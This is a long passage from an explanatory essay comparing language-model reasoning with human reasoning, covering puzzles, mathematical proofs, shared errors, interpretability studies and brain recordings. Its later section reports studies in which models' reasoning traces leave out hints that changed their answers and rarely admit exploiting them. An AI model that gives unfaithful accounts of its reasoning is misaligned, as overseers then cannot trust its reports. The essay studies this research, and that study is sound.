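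The assumption is doubtful even without the formula. Suppose a careful person gets 99.9% of moves right. She would complete the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi 77% of the time, the ten-disk one 36% of the time and the twelve-disk one only 2% of the time. Her success rate would fall abruptly because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and we wouldn't conclude from this that she had been matching patterns. Utsho and colleagues also report that gains on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others. This is better evidence of narrow skills, although practising Sudoku doesn't make a person much better at solving a Rubik's Cube either.

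Both sides agree that giving a model the method doesn't prevent the collapse, but they draw opposite conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues infer that the models are limited in following logical steps. Raju and Netrapalli infer that reasoning can't be what failed, because the prompt left no reasoning to do. The disagreement is partly about whether carrying out a known method reliably is part of reasoning. People usually separate the two when they judge each other. A student who explains long division correctly but gets the ninth digit wrong still understands long division. Her understanding would be more in doubt if she couldn't find the mistake when asked to check her work.

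Shojaee and colleagues did not test people, so their experiment can't show whether models are worse than humans at the puzzle. Someone who had to list 1,023 moves without disks or a pencil would probably make a mistake early. With real disks she could do much better, because she could see the current position instead of having to remember it.

### What a new proof reveals about the process

Mathematics competitions with newly written problems avoid much of the difficulty with recall. Keller and Eisenmann note that language models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems. The organisers choose new problems and require complete proofs. A model can't score this well by remembering whole solutions, though it can use techniques from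 thousands of earlier ones, as the human contestants do.

Blind trial and error can't explain these results either. A 30-line proof with 100 plausible ways to write each line has 100³⁰ = 10⁶⁰ possible versions, far too many to try. Something in the model has to favour useful steps over useless ones. This is good evidence of inference by Buckner's lenient standard, which requires the flexible use of past experience in a new situation.

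However, a proof shows little about how its author found it. Proofs are reliable because anyone can check each line without knowing who wrote it, but a correct proof looks the same whether it came from a sudden insight or a thousand failed attempts. Google DeepMind's 2025 system worked on many possible solutions at once, which no contestant can do. The company's AlphaProof system, which helped reach silver-medal level a year earlier, took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had nine hours for all six.

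AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can verify every step. Verification shows that the conclusion follows from the premises as written, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. It also doesn't show whether anything in the system corresponded to seeing why the theorem is true, which Boghossian's strict standard would require.

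### Whether models make the mistakes people make

Solving hard problems is evidence that a system reasons well, but only weak evidence that it reasons as people do, because there are many ways to reach a right answer. Mistakes can reveal more about whether it reasons as people do. Similarly, a teacher has more reason to suspect that two students worked together if they make the same odd error than if they give the same correct answer.

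The content effect is a well-known human error in which a problem's subject matter, rather than its form, changes how accurately people reason. The argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, though it sounds fine. Replacing "roses" with "dogs" makes the fault obvious. In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard found that people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable ones. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% and 56%.

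The Wason card task produces another content effect. Four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. A person has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has D on one side, it has 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a problem with the same form that asked them to check whether people drinking beer were over 19. About three quarters of the students got it right, while almost none solved the version with letters and numbers.

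In 2024 Lampinen and colleagues gave several language models and a group of people new problems of both kinds, along with simpler questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Like the people, the models judged syllogisms more accurately when the logic agreed with what is true in the world, and they did better on the card task when the rule was realistic. Using new problems matters because a model might answer "D and 7" to the original card task because that answer appears in hundreds of psychology textbooks.

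In the same year, Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues compared Google's PaLM 2 models with people on syllogisms. The larger models were more logical than both the smaller ones and the people. But even the largest model made some of the same systematic errors as people. For example, the order of the terms in a syllogism affected the model's answers, though that order is irrelevant to the logic.

Psychologists disagree about what content effects show even in people. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, describe two possibilities. People may have no purely logical rules, so that content is involved in every inference they make. Or they may have such rules, and their beliefs may interfere with them, as the habit of reading interferes with naming the ink colour in the Stroop task. In the second case, the errors would be failures of performance,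 not competence. The same two possibilities exist for models, and error rates alone can't decide between them for either people or models.

### Solution times and newly learned rules

In 2025 Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared which problems are hard for people and for a reasoning model. They measured how long people needed for each problem in seven kinds of reasoning task, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids, and counted the tokens in the model's traces. The problems that took people longer also tended to get longer traces. This was true both within a single kind of task and between kinds. Arithmetic was among the quickest for both people and the model, and the grid puzzles were the slowest.

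The match is interesting because nobody had trained the model to take longer where people do. But almost any sensible procedure needs more steps for a problem with more parts. Adding two six-digit numbers column by column takes longer than adding two-digit ones, whether a person, a model or a mechanical calculator does it. Quite different processes can produce the same pattern of times, a problem that Sternberg's experiments on remembered digits also raised.

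Loo and colleagues compared how people and models learn new rules. They used the experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues in which people learn from examples what makes an object "wudsy". For each of 112 rules, about 22 people had labelled about 75 objects, receiving the correct answers as they went along. Loo and colleagues described the same objects to models in words, such as "medium blue rectangle", and gave them the same history of correct labels. The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when learners had seen most of the evidence.

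| | 34 rules about single objects, such as "blue or small" | 78 rules that compare objects, such as "the only blue object" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-2, tested on fewer examples | 70% | 71% |

GPT-4 and Gemma 7B did slightly better than the average person on the simpler rules. The scores on the comparison rules are harder to interpret, because even GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 71%.

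Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state the rule it was using. For the simpler rules, its statements agreed with its own labels 96% of the time, but by the end it had found a rule equivalent to the true one in only 44% of cases. It tended to list features, so when the true rule was "circle or blue", it gave the equivalent "blue or (yellow or green circle)". It did badly when the rule was "circle or blue, but not both". For the comparison rules, none of its final statements was right. A probabilistic language of thought, the kind of model that had previously matched people best, found 82% of the simpler rules and 23% of the comparison rules.

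According to Loo and colleagues, language models nevertheless match people's behaviour on this task at least as well as the language-of-thought model does. That weakens one of the best arguments that people think with built-in logical symbols, since the language models have none. But the match doesn't show that people list features as GPT-4 does. Piantadosi and colleagues asked their participants to describe the rules, but the descriptions were too vague to use.

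In The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*, Roman Feiman, one of the researchers, said the results changed his mind about old arguments that neural networks could never reason logically. David Badre, a psychologist at Brown who was not involved, took the results to suggest that people and models rely on similar underlying computations. Jake Russin, a researcher in the same group as one of the study's authors, was more cautious, saying that training models to predict human language rewards mimicking human thinking, which makes it hard to tell shared principles from learned imitation.

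### A model trained on human choices

Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues designed their 2025 model, Centaur, to imitate human choices. They collected more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, and wrote each experiment out as text. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, to predict the choices.

The researchers tested Centaur on people whose data they had kept out of training. Its average penalty, calculated in the same way as in pretraining, was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for existing psychological models, each designed for a particular kind of experiment, and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur therefore typically gave about 64% probability (e^−0.44) to what a person chose, compared with 57% for the psychological models. It also made good predictions when the researchers changed an experiment's cover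 story or gave it an experiment with a new structure.

Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but doubt that it explains anything about how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could repeat lists of as many as 256 digits, while people can usually manage about seven. It would also produce a reaction time of a thousandth of a second, which no person could achieve. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions of some experiments with an order to always choose the option labelled J. A person would have obeyed, but on some tasks Centaur kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. It had apparently picked up regularities in those choices, such as people's tendency to repeat a choice that had been rewarded.

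The digit test provides the clearer of these objections. A person forgets an eighth digit because human memory is limited, and that limit affects nearly all her reasoning. Centaur reproduces some effects of the limit in experiments like those it trained on, but it doesn't have the limit. Binz and colleagues could reply that a good predictor is still useful for finding theories. They have used Centaur to find choices that it predicted and a simple theory did not, and then improved the theory.

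### What shared mistakes prove

A model can learn human mistakes from its training text, just as it can learn a human tone. Many of the people who wrote that text accept bad arguments when the conclusions are believable, so a model might learn to accept them too, however its own process works. Content effects like this one are therefore fairly weak evidence that models reason as people do. The evidence is even weaker in Centaur's case, because that model was trained on people's choices in psychology experiments.

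Similar mistakes are better evidence that models and people reason alike when the model is unlikely to have picked them up from its training text. People rarely write down which invented rules about coloured shapes confused them, or how many examples they needed to understand them. A model that struggles with the same rules at the same points probably didn't copy this from anyone, so the Brown study is better evidence of likeness than the card task, though less striking. People and models may still make the same mistakes because some rules are hard to learn from a few examples by any method. Researchers can reduce this worry by including other kinds of learner, as Loo and colleagues did, and checking that these make different mistakes.

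Mistakes that only models or only people make are often easier to interpret. When a model repeats 256 digits, or a person adds correctly in binary but loses her place after twenty columns of decimals, the difference is direct evidence that models and people don't use the same process, but not that either fails to reason. Training on checkable answers rewards a model for getting syllogisms right, so it should gradually remove the content effects the model picked up from human text. A model trained this way would make fewer of the mistakes people make than GPT-4 did, but it would be odd to conclude that it had stopped reasoning.

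## What happens inside a model when it solves a problem

Answers, mistakes and solution times are indirect evidence of how a problem was solved. With a language model, researchers can also examine the process directly, because they can read every number the network computes and change any of them partway through. Nobody can do that with a living brain. But the numbers aren't labeled, so researchers need a way to tell what they represent, if anything.

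### When an internal state represents something

Millière and Buckner explain the usual tests with an example from grammar. After "the keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", because the subject is "keys". A model that went by the nearest noun would choose "is". To choose correctly, a model needs some internal state that tracks whether the subject is singular or plural.

One test is whether the state carries this information. Researchers give the model many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, and train a probe on its internal vectors. If the probe then classifies new sentences correctly, the vectors carry the information. A simple probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. Take an invented vector with only two numbers, (2, 1), and a probe with weights 0.6 and 0.8 that reads a positive total as plural and a negative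 one as singular:

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, so the subject is plural

However, a system can carry information that it never uses. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the hand doesn't use that information. So researchers also test whether altering the information changes the model's behaviour to match. Subtracting 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) from the vector leaves (0.8, −0.6). The probe's total is now 0, which indicates neither singular nor plural. Subtracting twice as much leaves (−0.4, −2.2), for a total of −2.0, which indicates singular. If the model relies on this information, the first change should make it choose unreliably between "is" and "are", and the second should make it write "is". Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues in which erasing information about grammatical number damaged a model's grammar in this way.

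Philosophers add a third requirement, that the state can be wrong. Suppose certain neurons in a frog fire at flies and occasionally at bees. We could say that they represent flies and are sometimes wrong, or that they represent flies-or-bees and are never wrong. The usual reason for preferring the first description is that evolution kept these neurons because they helped frogs catch flies. Training can play the same role in a language model by keeping internal states that help with a particular task.

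With a standard of correctness, researchers can investigate errors. If a model writes "the key to the cabinets are", they can check whether the probe classifies the subject as plural. If it does, and shifting the vector towards singular makes the model write "is", the model probably misrepresented the subject as plural. If the probe classifies the subject as singular, the error probably arose later in the computation.

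Grammatical number is a fact about text, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models also represent the world. They cite studies in which a model's internal states for colours relate to each other in ways that mirror how the colours themselves relate. A model could represent a great deal without reasoning, so to find out whether it reasons, researchers have to see how one internal state leads to another.

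### From Dallas to Austin

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have stored a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

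Single units in a network often respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second, more readable network to reproduce what the small networks in the model's layers compute. Its units, called features, each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the others. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, "capital" activated features for naming a capital, and the two groups together activated features for saying "Austin".

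To check this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones. The answer changed to "Sacramento", so the model had used an intermediate step that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. But the trace also contained a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". In this case the model seems to have recalled the answer and worked it out at the same time.

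The paper also reports evidence of planning. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they activated features for "green", it wrote one ending in "green". So a model that produces one token at a time can still choose a word well in advance. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

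Lindsey and colleagues say that this kind of tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Tracing may also have worked best on the prompts that the model handles most tidily, so the Dallas and Austin example may not be typical.

### Procedures that work for any content

The step from Dallas to Texas depends on a fact about Dallas. A rule of logic works whatever the subject, and a transformer can learn at least one procedure that is similarly general. In 2025 Yiwei Wu and colleagues, including Millière, trained a small one to read programs like this:

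- b = 3
- a = 7
- c = a
- d = b
- e = c

To find the value of e, a reader has to trace it to c, then to a, then to 7. At first the network gave random numbers. Then it learned to favour values from the first few lines, a shortcut that might give 3 here. With more training, it learned to follow the chain. Wu and colleagues altered the network's internal vectors and found that particular attention heads passed the value from one line to the next, whatever the letters and numbers were. The network was trained only on this task, so the result shows that a transformer can learn this method but leaves open whether chatbots have learned it.

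Geonhee Kim and colleagues looked for something similar in models trained on ordinary text, mainly GPT-2. They found a circuit (a part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour) that completes syllogisms. Given "all dorps are mips, all mips are blue, therefore all dorps are", the circuit suppresses "mips", the term the two premises share, which leaves "blue". This works for any nouns, but it is a poor substitute for logic because it would also turn "some dorps are mips, and some mips are blue" into "some dorps are blue", which doesn't follow.

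Millière and Buckner report that a model's knowledge of the world can override this circuit when the logical conclusion is unbelievable. This looks like the kind of interference that error rates alone can't reveal, although the circuit's rule is cruder than logic.

### Othello-GPT's board

Researchers could read the Othello board from Othello-GPT's vectors, and the network also passed the second test. When researchers altered the vectors to represent one disc as belonging to the other player, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

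In 2024, a researcher known as jylin04 and colleagues described narrow rules that make this representation of the board look less orderly. One rule might apply only when someone has just played on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. Some of the rules conflict, and the network adds up their results. Millière and Buckner also see no evidence that the network plays out future moves to choose between them.

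These findings don't refute the earlier ones, because a network can represent the board and still update it in a messy way. The messiness matters most in unusual situations. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, and the models' routes were almost always valid. But when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell to 67%. Someone with a good map would have found a way round. However, a person who knows a city only from a few regular routes may also get lost at a detour, even though she is still thinking about where to go.

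### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. The paper, published by Anthropic in July, is mostly about Claude Sonnet 4.5. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI website Hugging Face, discusses what is new about the paper, since Anthropic had already traced hidden steps and planned rhymes. One difference is that Anthropic's 2025 method produces a separate diagram for each prompt, while the new method needs only one calculation per layer and can then be applied to any text.

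For each layer, the calculation estimates how a small change in a vector there would affect the model's final vectors, averaged over 1,000 texts:

J = average of (change in a final vector, here or later in the text) / (change in this layer's vector)

Gurnee and colleagues multiply an internal vector by J, then convert the result into token scores as the last layer does, which gives a ranked list of words. The averaging is meant to identify what a state tends to make the model say in general, not just in the present text. They call the method the Jacobian lens because such a table of rates of change is called a Jacobian in mathematics.

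When the model was given "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction in the vectors with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, similar replacements produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the list in that order in successive layers of Opus 4.5.

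The model could also use the same state to answer different questions. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. In a larger set of such tests, which also covered months, animals and number words, the replacement worked in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words.

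Some abilities didn't depend on these states. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside it. The model then answered "French" when asked what language a passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active word directions at each position, across enough layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but the model could still judge whether a review was positive or negative. It also did much better on maths problems when it could write out its steps, presumably because it could then keep results in the text instead of in its vectors.

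Gurnee and colleagues compare these states to a global workspace, which in one theory of the brain makes selected information available for speech and reasoning. The theory is about consciousness, but they take no position on whether models have experiences. They note that the lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, that some of its lists make no sense, and that it finds little in the first third of the layers. It also can't show how concepts are connected, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model has represented that spiders have eight legs.

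Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond, and published their comments as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies models' internals, reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B. This replication matters because outsiders can't examine Claude's internals.

Nanda also considered a simpler explanation, that a model naming the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital, without first identifying France. Replacing "France" would then work only because it also replaced part of "Paris". He thinks this is unlikely, because Gurnee and colleagues found that replacing the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than replacing the answer. But on some of the Qwen prompts he examined, the two replacements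 worked about equally well.

Patrick Butlin and colleagues, most of them at the research group Eleos AI, accept that models have a set of states they can report and reason with. They are less sure that these states form a single workspace, because some might be available for arithmetic and others for stories, with little connection between them. The lens selects states by their influence on later words, so it is not very surprising that the states it finds are unusually influential.

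The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain's workspace, are more enthusiastic and call the finding a landmark, but they point out differences between the model and people. About 25 word directions are active in the model at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory, though many of the 25 overlap in meaning. The brain sustains a thought with loops of activity, while a standard transformer makes one pass per token and can use anything earlier in the text.

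### Matching models to brain recordings

Researchers also compare models with people by matching the models' internal vectors to brain recordings. People read sentences in a scanner, and a model processes the same sentences. For each part of the brain, researchers find the weights that best predict its response from the model's vectors, then use those weights to predict responses to sentences they had left out. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses.

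In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models in this way, and the best one scored close to 100% on one set of scans. Brain scans are noisy, so researchers calculate the score by dividing the correlation by an estimate of the highest one possible, which was only about 0.3 for these scans. A score close to 100% therefore means that the model accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the recordings (0.3² = 0.09).

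Even the adjusted scores may reflect something simpler than shared processing. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same data. Sentences from the same passage were in both the training and test sets, and brain activity changes slowly, so a predictor that used only how close together in time people had read the sentences did better than the language models. When the researchers kept neighbouring sentences in the same set, sentence length, sentence position and the ordinary meanings of the words explained most of the models' remaining success.

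Even a better-controlled match between a model's internal states and brain activity wouldn't show that the two use the same procedure. When a woman and a pocket calculator add 47 and 38, both have internal states that depend on the digits. With data from enough sums, researchers could probably predict some of her brain activity from the calculator's circuits. Like probes, these studies detect information. They show that models and brains carry some of the same information, but the researchers didn't alter either one to test whether both use it in the same way. The best matches are also in the brain's language network, which shows little activity when people solve logic problems.

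### Whether the steps are inferences

Buckner's lenient standard requires procedures that generalise, and some of the steps found inside models meet it. The network that follows variables meets it most clearly. Claude probably meets it too, since it could use "China" in place of "France" for several different questions.

The Dallas trace does not rule out the view that models think only by association. Learned associations could lead from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". Swapping in California would then change the answer, as it did. Association less easily explains how the network handles variables, because e has no lasting link to 7. The next program may set e to 2, so the network has to work out the connection each time.

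Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's stricter standard requires sentence-like states and a logical rule. Millière and Buckner provide some evidence of suitable structure, describing models that attach a shared internal tag to a thing and its attribute. A model told that Ann lives in Rome and Bob in Oslo could use such tags to keep track of who lives where. But the syllogism circuit hardly follows a logical rule, since it gets the right answer by suppressing a word.

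Boghossian's standard is stricter still. It requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion, and none of these studies found a state that amounts to that. Shea asks only for a feeling that the conclusion follows, and Gurnee and colleagues may have found something loosely similar. When they made Claude begin an answer with a factual mistake, such as the wrong capital city, the lens showed words like "false". But noticing a false statement is different from noticing a bad argument. For example, the argument "roses need water and flowers need water, so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. Researchers could look for an internal signal that responds to arguments like this one but not to valid arguments on the same subject, then alter it to see whether the model stops rejecting the bad ones.

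## Whether people and models can report how they reached an answer

A simpler way to find out how a person or a model solved a problem is to ask. The explanation could be a record of the process, or the speaker could have made it up afterwards from what seemed likely. Stated reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Psychologists call it confabulation when people sincerely give a false account of why they did something.

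### Reasons people give after choosing

In the 1970s Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was best. From left to right, the pairs got 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. People said they chose their pair for its knit or workmanship. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned its position, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that position mattered.

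Nisbett and Wilson concluded in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. They proposed that people explain a choice by naming plausible causes, which an outsider could do equally well. In several of the studies they discussed, outsiders who had only read about the situation named much the same influences as the participants.

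Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes people supposedly can't report, and that a reanalysis of one supporting study showed people had some access to them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is aimed at. This seems at least partly right, because a shopper who says she preferred the knit may be reporting her judgement correctly even if she doesn't know that the position of the stockings influenced it.

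Johansson, Hall and colleagues noted in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that Nisbett and Wilson's article was widely cited but that no research programme was continuing its work. Their 2005 experiment had tested people's reasons more directly. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each. They then explained the choice while holding the photograph, but for three of the pairs the experimenter had used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected.

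People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still unnoticed after the experiment, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some people gave reasons that were true only of the face they had rejected. One participant mentioned liking earrings, which can't have been the reason for the choice because the woman in the chosen photograph wore none.

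This effect, called choice blindness, might mean that people also make up the reasons for their real choices. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes comparisons that found no significant difference in how certain, specific or emotional people's reasons were for their real choices and for the swapped faces. But true and false accounts can sound alike, and some participants may have just described what was attractive about the face in their hand. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also offers evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people detect swaps without reporting them.

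The most famous cases of confabulation come from people whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient, P.S., a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, received only the image of the claw. He then picked matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

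Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that constantly explains a person's behaviour, including in people with intact brains. That is a large generalisation from a few patients with severe epilepsy. P.S.'s left hemisphere had never received the information it needed, while an ordinary person's usually has. The patients' hemispheres may also be less separate than they seem. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients who could report whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view, although they couldn't compare objects on opposite sides.

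### Thinking aloud during a task

In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the value of a report depends on when and how researchers ask for it. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in her head can say "four sixes are 24, carry the two" as she goes, because those numbers are in her working memory. If someone asks her an hour later why she used that method, she has to remember or guess. Ericsson and Simon recommended asking people to say whatever passes through their minds, without explaining it.

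Talking could itself change how people think. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants and found that simply thinking aloud had practically no effect on how well people did, though it often made them slower. Asking people to explain their thoughts did change their performance, usually for the better.

Thinking aloud also has limits. The woman can report that she carried a two, but not how she remembered that four sixes are 24. So people can often report the intermediate results of slow, deliberate thinking, but not the process that produces each result. The passers-by who judged the stockings probably had few such results to report.

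### Hints that reasoning traces leave out

A reasoning model's trace looks like thinking aloud, because the model writes it before the answer. To test whether a trace omits something that affected the answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time. The hint might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, when B is wrong. If the model switches to B, they check whether its trace mentions the professor.

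In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models six kinds of hint and checked whether their reasoning traces mentioned them. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

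Young then tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. A second method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models, put the rate at 82.6%. The table shows the share of hints acknowledged by each of five models.

| Model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by keywords and three models |
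|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Qwen's score varies so much between judges that it is hard to call the model faithful or unfaithful. DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, an updated version of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. A percentage from one of these tests therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

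The kind of hint mattered too. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presenting the wrong answer as one the model had given in an earlier conversation. Part of this gap could be an artefact, because any change to a prompt can change an answer by accident, and an accidental switch counts as unfaithful even though the trace left nothing out. When Young only reordered the options to put a wrong answer first, 186 answers switched to it. If 186 switches were accidental under every hint, acknowledgement would rise to about 84% for the answer key and 50% for the earlier conversation, which still leaves a large gap.

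Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for keywords. The traces mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time, and the final answers only 28.6%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but people also leave out much of what they considered when they give an answer. Still, a reader who sees only the final answer usually wouldn't learn about the hint.

Traces can be unfaithful even without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions on ordinary questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, giving a plausible argument each time. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones but were not entirely faithful.

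### How Claude adds and how it says it adds

The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin also traced how it adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the sum at about 92, while a parallel path used the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

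Many textbooks describe that method, so the model could produce the explanation without access to its own computation. Nisbett and Wilson similarly said that people report what would plausibly lead to such an answer. The model also explained itself after answering, and Ericsson and Simon considered such reports less reliable than those made during the task. If it had written out each column before answering, the carried 1 would have been in the text for later steps to use.

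### Traces that have nothing to do with the problem

Even when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it may not use the steps in the way their words suggest. Millière and Buckner point out that when a person works through a proof on paper, each written step is a key part of the input to the next, but that this isn't necessarily so for a reasoning model.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with mazes. They trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. In the training examples, each path followed a record of a standard search procedure, which listed the squares it considered and their estimated distance from the goal. A program can check such a record step by step, unlike ordinary English. For some models, the researchers paired each maze with the search record from a different maze.

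| What the training examples contained | Mazes without loops, as in training | Cave-like mazes, unlike those in training |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | not tested |
| Correct search records | 79.9% | 62.1% |
| Records from other mazes | 83.3% | 95.4% |

The table shows how often the models found a valid path. The columns come from separately trained models, and those tested on caves had trained on mazes with randomly placed walls. In both cases, models trained on irrelevant records found valid paths more often than models trained on correct ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the path then raised accuracy without consistently making the records more valid. On mazes without loops, the accuracy of the model trained on correct records rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share of its successful paths that came with a valid record stayed above 97%. On randomly walled mazes, the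 corresponding model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of successful paths with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

It isn't clear why irrelevant records help. Writing any long record gives the network many more passes in which to compute, and a model trained on irrelevant records can't be misled by a mistake in one. These were small models trained for a single task, so the result doesn't show that the content of a record never matters. But Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion weights.

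The content does seem to matter in arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from a model's working made little difference. Replacing the written intermediate results with special tokens that store them also worked, and improved performance on five-digit multiplication. The model needed a place to keep the intermediate results, but mostly didn't need the sentences around them.

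*State over Tokens* (2025) therefore distinguishes the tokens a model uses to carry a computation forward from the same tokens read as English. Abacus beads likewise hold an intermediate result without showing how anyone reached it. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) objects to calling these tokens thinking at all. The maze results support its warning against reading too much into a line like "wait, let me check that", but they don't rule out that such a line sometimes leads to a check. To find out, researchers can change or delete steps and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, and Young notes that the effect varied a great deal between tasks.

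### Whether models can detect planted concepts

A model can describe its inner workings convincingly by imitating the descriptions in its training text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried to avoid this problem by planting concepts in Claude models and asking whether they noticed. For example, he recorded a model's internal vector when he asked it to talk about bread, and subtracted the average vector for other words. He then added the difference to the model's vectors while asking whether it detected an "injected thought".

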